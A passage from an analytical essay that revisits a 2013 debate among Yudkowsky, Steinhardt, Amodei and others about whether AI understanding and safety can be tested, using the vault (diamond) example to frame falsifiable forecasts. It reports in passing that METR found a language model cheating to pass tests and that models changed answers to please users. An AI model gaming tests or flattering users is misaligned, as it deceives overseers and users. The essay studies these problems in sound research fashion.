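Steinhardt answered that people may agree with something because they have thought it through or because of an emotional appeal, and that an AI could predict people better by separating these causes. What a person really wants might then be one of a thousand concepts in the AI, with nothing to mark it as special. Likewise, if Steinhardt is right, the predictor in the vault example will probably have separate concepts of what is in the vault and what people believe is there, but the designers will still have to get the AI to use the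 right one.

Amodei replied that an AI designed badly enough to be dangerous might also make basic mistakes about the world, and so fail before it could do much harm. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could work without being safe, even though it would have to work in order to be safe.

Steinhardt also pointed out that developers have good reasons to teach an AI goals that nobody can write down. For example, a program could watch how someone drives and infer how much they dislike bumpy or slippery roads. Developers now do something similar when they train models on human preferences. But people sometimes prefer a pleasant answer to a true one, so this only partly supports premise 5.

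### Whether a test would show success in time

Premise 6 requires understanding to develop before people rely on the system. They need a test to confirm that it has, but there is no agreement on what the test should measure. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety in its activations, another points to its excellent test scores, a third examines the history of its training, and the fourth asks whether it can feel anxious. They could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety.

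Human exams don't solve the problem. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate can handle new cases, but a model may have reached its score by a different method. If so, the score is weaker evidence that the model can handle new cases, and weaker still if developers trained it to do well on that exam.

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky raised a more basic difficulty, about whether test results carry over to new circumstances. He trusted statistical guarantees only for what they actually cover. If a thousand independent draws from the same barrel had all succeeded, he would accept that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. A standard formula agrees. After n successes and no failures,

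P(next trial fails) = 1/(n + 2),

if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. With n = 1,000, this is 1/1,002.

The formula applies only if the next trial is like the earlier ones. Testing an AI on 1,000 small footbridges gives much less assurance about a suspension bridge. Yudkowsky expected many circumstances to change at once when an AI became much more intelligent than people. An AI that can rewrite its own code also takes a new risk with each change. If each change had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, those goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes. Yudkowsky doubted that tests could establish even a 90% chance that such an AI would be safe.

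Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He argued that the world is always changing, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. He was also not convinced that designers have to build in safety from the ground up, since the more technical work they do on safety, the later they can add it. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision system that nobody understood in detail.

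The disagreement was narrower than these positions suggest. Yudkowsky was happy to use a learned vision system if people understood its learning algorithm and it only supplied beliefs, without choosing actions. He wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, especially the part that changes its own code, so that the risk wouldn't accumulate. He didn't want to prove theorems about the outside world, because he thought formal logic fitted it badly.

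Muehlhauser compared this with sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add backup hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars rovers benefit from a very restricted environment, and that the methods used for them may not carry over to more complicated environments.

Karnofsky suggested postponing many of these problems until researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on. This seems the most practical defence of premise 6, because people could increase their reliance on AI gradually as the tests improve. Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast for this.

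### What has happened since 2013

Steinhardt was right about which methods would scale up. The most capable AI systems now learn from data, and most of their knowledge isn't written in logic by people. He and Amodei also considered a general question-answering system fairly plausible. Yudkowsky thought that a question-answering system without goals would take 50 years longer to develop than a safe general AI. Language models now answer questions on almost any subject, but it is less clear that they lack goals, since METR found one of them cheating to pass tests.

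Yudkowsky's prediction about transparency has held up better. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei expected that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI wouldn't be too hard. Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later, which fairly describes what probes have achieved. His doubts about new circumstances also have some support, since probes trained on ordinary facts mostly failed when models changed their answers to please users.

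But researchers found these failures by experimenting on existing systems, much as Karnofsky had recommended. Those systems were also far weaker than the superintelligence Yudkowsky was worried about, so the failures do not show which side is right about superintelligence.

In 2013, Yudkowsky accepted a design in which an AI could find a proof by any method, as long as a reliable checker approved the proof and the part that found it wasn't a hostile superintelligence. This design has been very successful. AlphaProof uses it to combine statistical learning with formal rigour, though only for questions that people can state formally.

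MIRI has since moved from foundational research into policy and supports cooperation to halt AI progress, according to readers' comments on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The approach Yudkowsky defended in 2013, proving that an AI's reasoning stays reliable while it rewrites itself, therefore remains largely untested.

### What a forecast has to state

The claim that understanding will emerge with enough training can't be disproved, because its supporters can always say that more training is needed. To make it a testable forecast, they would have to name a mechanism that produces understanding, a measurement that would detect it, and a date by which it should appear.

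A prediction that understanding will develop needs more than a precise date. The expert in *Artificial Addition* who predicts success to within half an hour can't explain how more computing power would lead to addition. Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* names general methods that improve with computing power but sets no deadline. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress on the vault problem or have a clear sense of why it was hard. But they didn't say how to measure "significant progress", so people could disagree about whether the prediction came true.

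Lenat and Feigenbaum came closer, because their forecast that Cyc would learn by reading was specific enough for others to see that it had failed.

Researchers could adapt the vault example to make a similar forecast about truth. They could set up rooms where the camera sometimes misleads people while a hidden sensor records what happens. They would train a reporter only on cases where the camera is accurate, then question it about cases where the camera is misleading. There, a perfect direct translator would always agree with the hidden sensor, and a perfect human simulator never would.

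Someone who believes in eventual understanding could then predict that, by the end of 2028, reporters trained in this way will agree with the sensor in at least 90% of 1,000 misleading cases. They might reason that the predictor has to represent what is in the room, and that a reporter can learn to translate this representation more easily than it can learn to simulate a person. If the reporters agreed in only 40% of cases, the forecast would be wrong.

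This experiment would test premises 3 and 4. To test premise 5, researchers would also have to change the AI's internal record of where the diamond is and see whether the AI's plans change. The forecast should name the systems it covers, because Yudkowsky's objection about new circumstances would still apply to much more capable ones. Premise 6 would require the forecast's date to come before anyone trusts the AI with a real diamond.
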